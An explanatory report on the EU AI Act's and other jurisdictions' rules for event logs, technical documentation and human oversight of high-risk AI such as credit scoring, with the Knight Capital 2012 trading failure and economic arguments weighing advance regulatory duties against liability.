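# Audit logs, documentation and human oversight for deployed AI systems: why regulators require them and how the rules are enforced

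## What the rules require: logs, documentation and human oversight

Regulators increasingly require audit logs, technical documentation and human oversight from organisations that sell or use artificial intelligence (AI) in decisions about people's credit, jobs or public benefits. All three are controls, which are technical or organisational measures that prevent, detect or limit errors. An audit log, or event log, is a record that a system writes automatically as it runs, showing what happened and when. Technical documentation is the written description of the system's purpose, design, data, testing, limits and risk controls. Human oversight is an arrangement that lets named people understand, monitor, override or stop the system. The fullest version of these duties is in the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that the EU amended in July 2026. Its rules on logs, documentation and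 oversight do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

Suppose a woman applies for a loan, and her bank turns her down because a machine-learning model it bought from a software company gives her a credit score below the bank's cut-off. Under rules like the EU's, the event log for her application would record the time, the model version, the input data, the score and perhaps the name of an employee who looked at it. The technical documentation would describe the model as a whole, including its purpose, which past loans its developers used to train it, how often it is wrong and for whom. Human oversight would require someone, such as a credit officer, who understood the score's meaning and limits and had the authority to approve the loan anyway.

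### Providers, deployers and high-risk systems

The Act divides duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its own work. In the loan example, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A bank that builds a scoring model for its own use is both. A bank that buys one can become the provider by putting its own name on the system or modifying it substantially. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the whole Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the definitions in Article 3 and the rule on changing roles in Article 25.

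The duties apply only to high-risk AI systems, and Article 6 defines two categories of these. The first is AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, or is itself such a product, where the law requires a third-party assessment before sale. The second is AI for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, in areas such as hiring, education, policing, border control and essential services. The list includes credit scoring, except when it is used to detect fraud. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives a credit score that prevents someone from getting a loan as an example of high risk.

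A provider can exempt a listed system from the category if the system poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task. The provider must then document its assessment before launch, register the system, and give the assessment to authorities on request. Systems that profile people can't be exempted, and scoring a person's creditworthiness almost certainly counts as profiling.

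The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act and narrowed the product route. AI that only adds convenience, efficiency or non-safety quality control is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The regulation also moved machinery largely out of the Act and into the sectoral law for machinery, which must include equivalent requirements by August 2028.

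These requirements are not limited to machine learning. The Act covers systems that infer from their input how to generate an output, and the amended text includes a category for symbolic AI and expert systems, which work from encoded knowledge. It is less clear whether the Act covers a plain points-based scorecard.

### Technical documentation: Articles 11 and 18

The provider must draw up the technical documentation before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date. An authority should be able to judge from the documentation whether the system meets the Act's requirements.

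Annex IV sets the minimum contents, and they are demanding. For the credit model, the software company would have to explain:

- what the model optimises for, its general logic, and the main design choices with the reasons and assumptions behind them;
- any pre-trained components from other firms, and how it changed them;
- where the training data came from, and how people selected, labelled and cleaned it;
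- how accurate the model is overall and for specific groups of people, and which unintended outcomes are foreseeable;
- what human oversight the model needs, and which technical features help a deployer interpret its output.

The documentation must also include test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. It must describe the risk management system, record relevant changes over the AI system's life, and include the plan for monitoring it after sale.

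Smaller firms may supply all this in a simplified form, which the Commission has to design. The 2026 amendment extended this option, which was already open to small and medium-sized enterprises, to "small mid-caps". Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the thresholds as fewer than 750 employees and either turnover of no more than €150 million or a balance sheet of no more than €129 million. Many specialist AI vendors will qualify.

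Article 18 sets the retention period, the minimum time someone must keep a record, at ten years for technical documentation. The period starts when the system enters the market, not when the provider retires it. If the bank refuses a loan nine years after the model went on sale, the provider only has to keep the file for one more year, unless a later version has started a new ten-year period.

### Event logs: Articles 12, 19 and 21

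Article 12 is short. A high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over its lifetime, and the logging must capture events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or may have undergone a substantial modification;
- helping the provider monitor the system after sale;
- helping the deployer monitor it in operation.

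The three purposes do not include explaining a refusal to an individual applicant. A log that serves them may well help the applicant, but the article does not require anyone to design it for that use.

The Act specifies what a log entry must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must record at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. For other systems, including credit scoring, the Act leaves the fields to the provider's judgement and to technical standards, which were still late when the EU amended the Act. The entry in the loan example is what a careful provider would record.

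Providers (Article 19) and deployers (Article 26) must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, can change that minimum. Each party's duty covers only the logs under its control. If the model runs on the software company's servers, the company may hold all the logs and the bank very few, so their contract matters a good deal.

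Because the minimum retention period is six months for logs and ten years for documentation, an applicant who complains after eight months could find a complete file on how the model works but no record of what it did with her application. This risk depends on the sector. Banks must keep these logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires, so that law's retention rules will often determine how long the logs are kept. The Act has no equivalent provision for employers screening job applicants. Its requirement that the retention period suit the system's purpose might mean a longer period for hiring tools, but no authority has yet had occasion to say so.

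Article 21 requires providers to respond to a reasoned request from an authority by handing over the information and documentation that demonstrate conformity and giving access to the logs they control. The request normally comes from a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks whether products, including AI systems, comply with EU law. For a bank's lending systems, this is normally the national financial supervisor, which already supervises the bank. Article 74 also gives the authority full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data. The authority can get access to source code only if it needs the code to assess conformity and has already exhausted other tests and audits or found them insufficient.

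### Human oversight: Articles 14 and 26

Article 14 concerns design. The provider must build the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, either through features in the system itself or through measures that it specifies for the deployer to carry out. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and watch for anomalies;
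- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without adequate checking;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. In the loan example, oversight works only if the software company gives the credit officer a score she can interpret and a way to overrule it, and the bank makes sure that she knows how to do both and that her decisions to overrule it stand.

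Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires a person to review every decision. The bank could let the model refuse thousands of applications a week while the officer monitors error rates and picks out unusual cases, and that could satisfy the wording of both articles. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum uses if they consider it disproportionate.

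Article 26 also requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions for use, make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative, monitor the system, and tell people when a listed system makes or helps make a decision about them. If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authority. Financial institutions satisfy the monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules of financial services law.

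A lender that uses credit scoring also falls under Article 27. Before first using the system, it must assess the effect on fundamental rights, describing who is likely to be affected, what could go wrong, how human oversight will work and how people can complain. It must then send the results to the market surveillance authority. The article covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, lenders, and life and health insurers, so most private deployers of high-risk systems don't have this duty.

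### Monitoring and incident reports: Articles 72 and 73

Article 72 requires a provider to keep collecting and analysing data on a system's performance after the sale, throughout the system's lifetime, and to check that it still complies. The credit model may have been accurate when the company tested it but poor three years later, after interest rates have moved, so the provider must have a plan for detecting such changes. The original Act provided for a binding template for these plans. In 2026 the European Union dropped it in favour of guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, arguing that providers could then fit monitoring to their own organisation.

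Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, which include a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link to the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or an infrastructure disruption. Until it has told the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes.

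For credit scoring, the relevant category is fundamental rights. If the model marked down applicants from one ethnic group, in breach of EU discrimination law, that would be a serious incident even if nobody suffered physical harm. But a discriminatory pattern in loan refusals is harder to notice than a power cut. Because the deadline runs from when the provider becomes aware of the incident, it may never start for a provider that monitors badly.

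### Dates and fines

The duties for listed uses such as credit and hiring were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved that date to 2 December 2027 because standards and national authorities were not ready. For AI in regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028. The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III (Articles 6 to 27), so Articles 72 and 73 kept the original date. However, those two articles apply only to high-risk systems, and the rule that defines such systems is among those postponed, so on a natural reading they do not yet cover any systems.

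Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt from the rules unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The recitals of the amending regulation explain that this exemption covers the type and model of system, not just the individual copies already sold. If the software company lawfully sells one copy of its credit model in November 2027, it can still sell the same unchanged model in 2029 with no additional obligations. It is unclear how much retraining counts as a significant design change, which matters to lenders because they refit their models regularly. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption is temporary, and providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030.

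Breaches of the provider and deployer duties in Articles 16 and 26, which include documentation, logging and oversight, carry a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A bank with a turnover of €2 billion would face a ceiling of €60 million. For small firms and small mid-caps, the lower figure applies, so a vendor with a turnover of €4 million would face a ceiling of €120,000. Giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request carries a separate maximum of €7.5 million or 1%. Papers on AI logging and oversight sometimes give the maximum as 7% of turnover, but that figure (or €35 million, if higher) applies to the practices that Article 5 prohibits outright, such as social scoring.

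The 3% fine does not apply to the impact assessment in Article 27, so the penalty for a lender that skips it will usually depend on national law.

### Other regimes

South Korea's AI law took effect on 22 January 2026. According to Faegre Drinker's *US and International Developments in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it requires risk management plans, human oversight and advance notice to users in "high impact" areas such as financial screening. Companies that violate the law face penalties, as they do in the EU.

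Colorado, by contrast, has loosened its rules. Its 2024 AI Act, the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States, would have required deployers of high-risk systems to run risk management programmes. In May 2026, weeks before the Act was due to take effect, the governor signed a replacement that Morrison Foerster (2026) call a lighter-touch regime. The new law applies to decisions from 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted at the time that a pending legal challenge by the AI company x.AI could delay it. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* (2026) lists the remaining requirements as transparency, notice, recordkeeping and human review for automated tools that make or materially influence consequential decisions. Deployers must keep records for three years, according to Particle.news' *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces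 2024 Rules* (2026). The EU's minimum for logs is six months. Individuals cannot sue under the Colorado law, which the state's Attorney General enforces (Wilson Sonsini, 2026).

Two California state bodies completed regulations on automated decisions in 2025. The Civil Rights Council's employment rules, in effect since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. The California Privacy Protection Agency's rules cover decisions about lending, housing, health care and employment where technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. As adopted, they require businesses, from 1 January 2027, to give notice before using the technology and, with exceptions, to offer a way to opt out.

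US banks have worked under guidance on "model risk", the danger of loss from flawed or misused models, since 2011. The original guidance asked them to document, validate and monitor the models they relied on. The federal banking agencies replaced it in April 2026. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the OCC, which regulates national banks, sets out the new guidance. It still covers development, validation, monitoring and governance, and it applies to machine-learning credit scorers. It excludes simple arithmetic and deterministic rule-based software. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies consider too novel. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) described the agencies' request for information on those systems as still planned. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion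 in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and a bank will not draw "supervisory criticism" solely for ignoring it.

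## The case for requiring controls before harm occurs

The AI Act's rules on logs, documentation and oversight are advance duties, which means that the law requires the control to be in place before any harm has occurred. A provider that builds a credit model without an event log breaks the law even if the model never makes a mistake. Such duties need a justification, because they impose costs on every operator, including those whose systems would never have hurt anyone. The case for them runs as follows:

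1. Automated systems repeat an error faster than people notice it.
2. The people harmed often cannot see that a system made an error.
3. Only the organisation running the system can create evidence of what it did, and only at the time.
4. The duty to have controls and keep records must therefore come before the harm.

The claim that speed makes errors worse comes up often in financial regulation. In a settlement with a stockbroker, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission wrote that without appropriate controls, the speed of automated trading can turn "an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". A clerk who misreads a lending rule may make a few dozen bad decisions before a colleague notices, but software with the same mistake repeats it in every case it handles until somebody stops it.

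Another problem is that nobody may notice the harm. The woman in the loan example gets the same refusal she would have got if the model had worked properly and she had been a poor risk. She can't compare her score with other people's, so she has no reason to complain and the bank has less reason to check. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes the same difficulty in food processing, where contamination is hard to trace to a particular plant, so plants have too little incentive to prevent it.

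The claim about evidence is mainly an argument for logs. If nobody recorded the model version and the input data when the bank refused the loan, an investigator two years later may be unable to reconstruct either. Delay matters less for technical documentation, since a provider can still describe its model after a complaint, although that description will be less trustworthy than one written before. The claim about evidence does not support human oversight, which is justified instead as a way to stop errors early.

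The conclusion also depends on two assumptions missing from the list: that the controls prevent or reveal enough harm to be worth their cost, and that operators wouldn't adopt them on their own.

### Scale as a reason to regulate: Article 7

The AI Act itself treats scale as a reason to regulate. Article 7 lets the European Commission add new uses to the high-risk list in Annex III. A new use must fall within an area already on the list and pose at least as much risk as the uses already there. To judge that risk, the Commission must consider eleven criteria, which appear in paragraph 2 of the article in Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act. Four of them bear directly on the argument above:

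- how widely organisations use the system, or are likely to use it;
- how severe the harm could be, and whether it could affect many people or fall disproportionately on one group;
- how far people depend on the outcome, particularly if they can't reasonably opt out;
- how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome.

Credit scoring is understandably already on the list. A single vendor's model may score applicants at many banks, a person who needs a mortgage can't opt out of having a credit score, and by the time a bank corrects a mistake the house may have gone to another buyer. The Act treats any outcome that damages health, safety or fundamental rights as hard to reverse, even where common sense would not, so a bank could not answer a finding of discrimination by saying that it can rerun the application.

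Two of the other criteria also favour early action. The Commission must consider harm that a system has already caused, but "significant concerns" about likely harm count as well, so it can act before anyone is harmed. It must also consider whether existing EU law offers effective redress, but the Act expressly excludes claims for damages from this assessment, so an injured person's ability to sue for compensation is no reason to keep a use off the list.

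The Commission must also weigh the system's benefits, and the article doesn't set how much each criterion should count. Once a use is on the list, the basic duties are the same at any scale, so a credit union that scores 300 applicants a year has the same ones as a bank that scores three million. The criteria show that EU legislators accepted the argument from scale, but whether that argument is correct depends partly on whether the errors of automated systems tend to occur together.

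### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Few automated errors are documented in as much detail as the one at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, a fault in its software ran for about 45 minutes and cost it more than $460 million. The software, an order router called SMARS, used no machine learning. It took each customer's "parent" order and sent one or more smaller "child" orders to exchanges to fill it.

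The SEC traced the fault to 2003, when Knight stopped using a router function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. Power Peg had relied on a counter that added up the shares traded and stopped the child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code but did not retest Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg would have kept sending orders indefinitely if anything had switched it on.

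Seven years later, Knight wrote new code to take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors, due to start on 1 August 2012. The code was supposed to replace Power Peg and reused its flag, a yes/no setting attached to an order. Setting the flag to "yes" would run the new code on servers that had it and Power Peg on any that didn't. Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time, and a technician missed one of the eight.

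On 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and sent child orders continuously, regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were complete, but that information never reached the router. From 212 customer orders, Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, roughly 1,500 a second, covering more than 397 million shares.

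Knight's staff tried to find the fault while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and Power Peg started running on those as well. By the time they stopped the orders, Knight held a net long position of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and a net short position of about $3.15 billion in 74 others.

In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half the volume, so some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones.

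The SEC identified controls that could have interrupted this sequence at almost every step:

| When | Missing control | What it could have interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | A written rule to retest old code after changing it | Power Peg staying on the servers without a working counter |
| From 27 July 2012 | A second technician to review the installation | The eighth server going live without the new code |
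| 8:01 to 9:30 am, 1 August | A procedure for acting on automated error messages | The market opening with the fault still in place |
| From 9:30 am | A comparison of orders leaving the router with orders entering it | The flood of duplicate orders |
| As positions grew | An automatic stop at a firm-wide capital limit | The build-up of billions of dollars in unwanted shares |
| During the response | Written incident procedures, including when to disconnect | The removal of working code, and the delay in shutting the router down |

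The easiest of these safeguards was a review by a second technician, which might have taken a few minutes. The SEC concluded that this "simple double-check" could have averted the event. Almost any missing safeguard looks obvious after an accident, and Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, so that conclusion calls for some caution. But the firm clearly knew how to build such controls. Other groups at Knight had written procedures for installing code, and one trading group had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies that exceeded their profit-and-loss limits. Knight hadn't extended either control to the router.

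The unwanted shares piled up in an internal account with a nominal limit of $2 million, and senior staff at Knight saw the position growing when the market opened. Their monitoring tool displayed trades only after they had happened, didn't show the limits, raised no alerts, and fell behind when volumes were high. Because the account also held positions from several other sources, nobody could quickly tell where the new ones were coming from. Human monitoring is poorly suited to errors that happen faster than people can respond. The speed argument therefore supports automatic stops, with thresholds that people choose in advance, more strongly than it supports a stop button that someone must first realise they need to press.

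An internal system had also sent 97 emails about the problem to a group of Knight staff, starting at about 8:01 am. The emails named the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Separate orders, meant for trading before the market opened, had triggered them. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30 or used them afterwards to diagnose the fault. A duty to keep logs would have changed nothing here, because Knight already had a written record of the problem almost an hour and a half before it cost the firm any money, but nobody was responsible for reading it. The AI Act also requires deployers to monitor their high-risk systems, but it largely lets them decide, within the provider's instructions, who reads the logs and how often.

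Knight is a less useful example of harm that victims can't see, because the fault showed up within minutes, the evidence survived, and the firm itself lost the most. The usual reason to expect that operators won't adopt controls unprompted is that other people bear the losses from their errors. Knight lacked the controls even though it bore most of the loss, which suggests that firms can neglect rare, large risks even when their own money is at stake.

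### The rule that Knight broke

US law already required most of these controls. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to establish, document and maintain controls on the risks of that access. The controls must block erroneous or duplicate orders, and orders that would take the firm past a pre-set capital limit. Brokers must review the controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule. Brokers had to meet the first requirements from 14 July 2011, more than a year before the incident, and the last from November 2011.

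Before the first deadline, Knight's compliance department discussed the firm's controls with business and technology staff and concluded that they satisfied the rule. The review mostly consisted of listing the existing controls and confirming that they worked as intended. It didn't cover what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The written description of the controls was late and incomplete, and its first narrative version left out a trading group responsible for a significant share of Knight's orders. Later reviewers had to spend much of their time correcting the document before they could begin their evaluation.

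In October 2011 Knight had a smaller accident. One of its trading desks kept using test data from a weekend disaster-recovery exercise after the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that desk's system and added an item to a checklist, but it didn't ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. The following March the chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, but the rule required him to certify that the controls did comply. The SEC accepted that the wording was an unintentional error but still counted it as a violation.

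Knight paid a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of what the fault had cost it, and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. When it announced the settlement, the SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

Supporters of advance duties can fairly say that Knight's failure is no evidence that compliance would have failed, because Knight broke the rule. The rule described the automatic stop and the block on duplicate orders quite precisely. But the case weakens the argument that a law requiring these controls would have prevented the harm, even if the controls themselves would have. Knight was in breach for over a year, believed it was compliant, and faced no enforcement action until after the loss.

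### Why regulators require processes instead of results

Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify and estimate the foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, update the analysis with data from actual use, and adopt measures to deal with the risks. The article does not prescribe a specific technology or set a required result, such as a maximum error rate. The remaining risk must be "acceptable", but the article gives no figure for this.

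Coglianese and Lazer call this approach management-based regulation, in which the law requires firms to plan, document and check their own risk controls without prescribing a technology or a result. They argue that it makes most sense when the result is difficult or expensive for the regulator to measure, which rules out a performance standard, and when firms differ too much, or change too quickly, for one technology to suit them all.

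Their main example is food safety. US meat inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, a method known as "poke and sniff" that can't detect microbes. Laboratory tests can, but the results may arrive after the meat has left the plant. Food plants also vary widely in what they make, from milk to meat-topped pizza. So in 1996 the US Department of Agriculture required meat and poultry firms to identify the points in their own production where contamination could occur, set a limit for each point, monitor it, and keep records. The department also kept some direct tests for bacteria.

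The paper predates the AI Act by two decades, but credit scoring fits the first condition rather well. When a bank refuses a loan, it never learns whether the applicant would have repaid, so nobody can directly count the creditworthy applicants the model rejected. The second condition fits high-risk AI as a whole, since the same articles cover exam grading, border control and CV screening. The fit is imperfect because a regulator can measure some results, such as approval rates for different groups, and could set standards for those.

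Another reason to regulate the process is that firms may prefer not to know about their own risks. Coglianese and Lazer model this as a two-stage decision. A firm first decides whether to pay the cost of planning, *C*, which covers studying its own risks. If it plans, it learns the payoff from acting on its findings, *M*, and decides whether to act. Without regulation, the firm plans only if the expected payoff, E(*M*), exceeds *C*, and acts only if *M* is positive.

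In their example, there is a 10% chance that planning will reveal a change that saves the firm $1 million, and otherwise it reveals nothing of value. E(*M*) is then $100,000, and the firm will plan if that costs less than $100,000. If there is also a 10% chance that planning will reveal a problem whose solution benefits only the public, and the regulator will force the firm to spend $2 million on it, E(*M*) becomes $100,000 − $200,000 = −$100,000, and the firm is better off not planning. A lender deciding whether to test its credit model for ethnic disparities is in much the same position. If the law requires it to fix any disparity it knows about, but not to test for one, the lender saves money by not testing.

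Coglianese and Lazer think that in the most common case, neither planning nor acting on the plan pays for the firm, so the regulator has to require both and back both with penalties. Those penalties may have to be large. Suppose that planning costs $50,000 in the example above. Planning then leaves the firm $150,000 worse off, so it will plan only if the expected penalty for not planning is higher than that. If the regulator catches one offender in twenty, the fine must exceed $3 million. The AI Act caps the fine at €120,000 for a vendor with a turnover of €4 million, which at the same odds is an expected penalty of at most €6,000. That is far below the loss in the example, although a small vendor's costs would be lower and authorities can also order a system off the market.

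Enforcement is also difficult because inspectors have to judge whether a plan is any good. The US Food and Drug Administration could visit each fish processor only once a year and examined a single product line. About half the time that line wasn't running, so the inspector reviewed paperwork. Three years after the rules took effect, most fish processors still had plans that didn't comply. Coglianese and Lazer also point out that a firm has little reason to write down a hazard that inspectors are unlikely to find, especially if it is expensive to fix. Yet firms were allowed to write their own plans because they know about such hazards and regulators don't.

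The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, a study of pipelines and offshore oil, found similar problems with staffing. Auditing a company's risk management takes more skill than checking for a particular valve, and the US pipeline regulator struggled to hire and keep people who could do it, partly because private firms paid more. Many small gas utilities had few engineers and preferred rules that specified exactly what to do over flexible ones, and the regulator helped develop a simple computer program to help them write their plans. Small AI vendors may well also prefer more specific rules than those in Article 9.

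The National Academies also found that regulators in these industries usually combine the approaches, setting specific requirements for well-understood risks and a broader planning duty for the rest. The market access rule has this structure. The AI Act partly shares it, with specific requirements that logs be kept for at least six months and that two people check biometric matches.

### Do planning duties change outcomes?

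Some of the best evidence comes from pollution control. During the 1990s, 14 US states passed laws that required manufacturing plants to plan how they would reduce toxic chemicals but did not limit how much they could release. Bennear (2007) could therefore compare these plants with plants in states that had no such law. *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* uses data on just over 31,000 plants over several years. It examines whether plants under the planning laws had larger changes in the quantity of toxic chemicals released, did more to prevent pollution, or reported fewer chemicals to the Toxics Release Inventory, the federal register of such releases.

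Plants with the duty cut their releases by more than comparable plants did, and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, put the difference in reductions at nearly 60,000 pounds (about 27 tonnes). They don't give a baseline, so it is hard to say whether the effect is large or small.

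The design is much better than a simple before-and-after comparison, because a national trend, such as cleaner technology, would have affected plants in all the states. It can't entirely rule out that the 14 states differed in other ways, such as in how strictly they enforced their other environmental laws.

The data are also imperfect because plants report their own data, and only for chemicals that they use in quantities above a threshold. A plant that drops just below the threshold seems to have cut its releases to zero. In *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, a progress report on the research project that included Bennear's study, Stavins and Miller estimated that this effect could account for up to 40% of the apparent decline in Massachusetts. That figure applies to the state's overall decline, not to the gap between regulated and unregulated plants, so it doesn't mean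 that 40% of the effect Bennear found isn't real. Still, some of the improvement may exist only in the reports, which is a problem for a policy that relies on firms' own records.

Results elsewhere are mixed. Coglianese and Nash describe a voluntary programme for metal finishers in which many of the improvements had happened before it started. Where manufacturers required their suppliers to adopt environmental management systems, the suppliers reported progress on energy use, recycling and spills, but not on other measures. Coglianese and Nash conclude that such strategies deserve more use but are too unreliable to be the mainstay of environmental protection.

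How much of this applies to AI depends on how much firms gain from the controls. A plant that finds a way to use less of a toxic chemical often saves money. Massachusetts relied on this, and required plants to write plans but not to carry them out. In a survey that Coglianese and Lazer cite, about 80% of plants had carried out at least some of their projects anyway. AI operators have a similar motive for some controls. A lender profits from a more accurate model, and Knight would have saved a great deal of money by having a second technician. But a lender gains little from storing logs that a refused applicant could later use against it. The pollution studies are therefore better evidence for duties to test and plan than for duties to keep logs.

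## The case for relying on liability and existing law

The main alternative to imposing duties in advance is liability after the fact, which arises only once someone shows harm or a breach of general law. Supporters point out that general law already applies to AI. If a bank's credit model turns people down because of their ethnicity, the bank breaks discrimination law, just as it would if a clerk had made the decisions. A vendor that exaggerates its model's accuracy breaks the law on misleading advertising, and a firm that carelessly releases a faulty system can be liable for negligence. In 2025, Massachusetts reached a settlement with Earnest, a student lender that used AI models in lending decisions, without relying on an AI statute.

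Firms that expect to pay damages should also choose the right controls without a regulator choosing for them. A bank that pays for its model's mistakes gains from any control that costs less than the losses it prevents, and has no reason to buy one that costs more. A uniform legal duty applies whether or not the control is worth its cost, even to harmless systems, and is harder on small firms because they have fewer customers to spread the cost over.

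Rules can also come too early. Once a law fixes what a test report must contain, firms will produce that report even if researchers later find a better test. US banking regulators seem to have had a similar worry in April 2026, when they left generative and agentic AI out of their model risk guidance because they considered it too novel. A court hearing a negligence case can instead ask what a careful firm would have done at the time.

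### Shavell's comparison of liability and regulation

Whether liability or regulation controls a risk better depends on four factors, as Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), an economic analysis that appeared in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984:

- whether the firm or the regulator knows more about the risk;
- whether the firm could pay for all the harm it might do;
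- whether it might escape a lawsuit;
- how much each method costs to administer.

His companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), puts the first three into a mathematical model. A firm spends *x* on care. The more it spends, the lower the probability of an accident, *p*(*x*), although each extra dollar helps less than the one before. An accident causes harm *h*. The best level of care for society is the one that minimises the total expected cost:

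*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*

Under liability, the firm pays only if someone sues, which happens with probability *q*, and it can't pay more than its assets, *y*. It therefore minimises:

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

If *q* is below 1, or *y* is below *h*, the firm takes too little care. But the regulator can't observe each firm's *h*, so it sets one standard for all firms, based on the average. Low-risk firms then spend too much on care and high-risk firms too little.

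Suppose the vendor of a credit model has assets of €1 million, and a fault in the model could cost loan applicants €10 million. Extra testing would cost €150,000 and cut the chance of the fault from 5% to 2%. The testing is worthwhile for society because a reduction of 3 percentage points in the risk of a €10 million loss lowers expected harm by €300,000. But the vendor can lose at most €1 million, so the testing saves it only €30,000 in expected losses, and it won't pay for it. A bank with ample assets would pay for the testing if it expected to compensate every victim. If only one victim in ten sued, the bank would also save only €30,000 and wouldn't pay for the testing.

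In Shavell's example, each firm's accident would cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, with every amount equally common. A regulator acting alone would do best to make each firm spend $86.12 on care. The table gives his results for three combinations of assets and lawsuits.

| Firm's assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Better single method | Best standard alongside liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
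| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

In the first two rows, combining the two methods works better than using either alone. The standard can be lower than $86.12 because the threat of damages makes the riskier firms do more than the minimum. In the third row, liability is too weak to add anything. In this basic model, liability alone is best only if victims always sue and firms can always pay. An extension adds the case where firms overestimate their own risk and so already take more than enough care.

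This supports the liability view less strongly than its supporters might hope, but the model leaves out administrative costs, which Shavell thought favoured liability. It also assumes that a regulator demands the same level of care from everyone. Article 9 of the AI Act avoids some of the waste this causes, since each provider designs its own risk controls. The duties to keep logs and documentation are closer to the model's uniform standard.

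### What the lender knows and what it can pay

One argument for relying on liability for a lender's credit model is that the bank and its vendor know how the model works, whom it scores and where it tends to go wrong, while a supervisor has to ask. But this advantage is smaller than it seems, because a bank can't check whether the applicants it refused would have repaid and, as in Coglianese and Lazer's example, may be better off not looking for problems. A supervisor that examines dozens of lenders may also notice a flaw that each of them would miss. In Shavell's extended model, the case for regulation is stronger when firms underestimate a risk that the regulator understands.

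Liability works better when a firm can pay for the harm it causes. A large bank can compensate thousands of applicants, but the small vendor can't, which is a reason to impose advance duties on it. An applicant would normally sue the bank, and a bank that expects to pay damages has good reason to question its vendor closely before buying. But a vendor can supply many banks, and it would go bankrupt if they all tried to recover their losses from it. Liability therefore has the least effect on small vendors, which are also the firms least able to afford compliance with advance duties.

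### Whether a refused applicant could sue

The chance that whoever caused a harm will escape a lawsuit is a strong reason for advance duties. Shavell thought liability worked well for ordinary accidents, such as a tree falling on a neighbour's garage, because everyone knows who caused the damage. He thought it worked badly where victims can't trace the harm to its source, where the harm takes years to appear, or where it is spread so thinly that no single victim would find it worthwhile to sue. His examples were mostly pollution and health hazards, but a faulty credit model shares at least two of these features, since its harm is hard to trace and thinly spread. Even if the woman in the loan example discovered a mistake in her score, a lawsuit might cost more than she lost.

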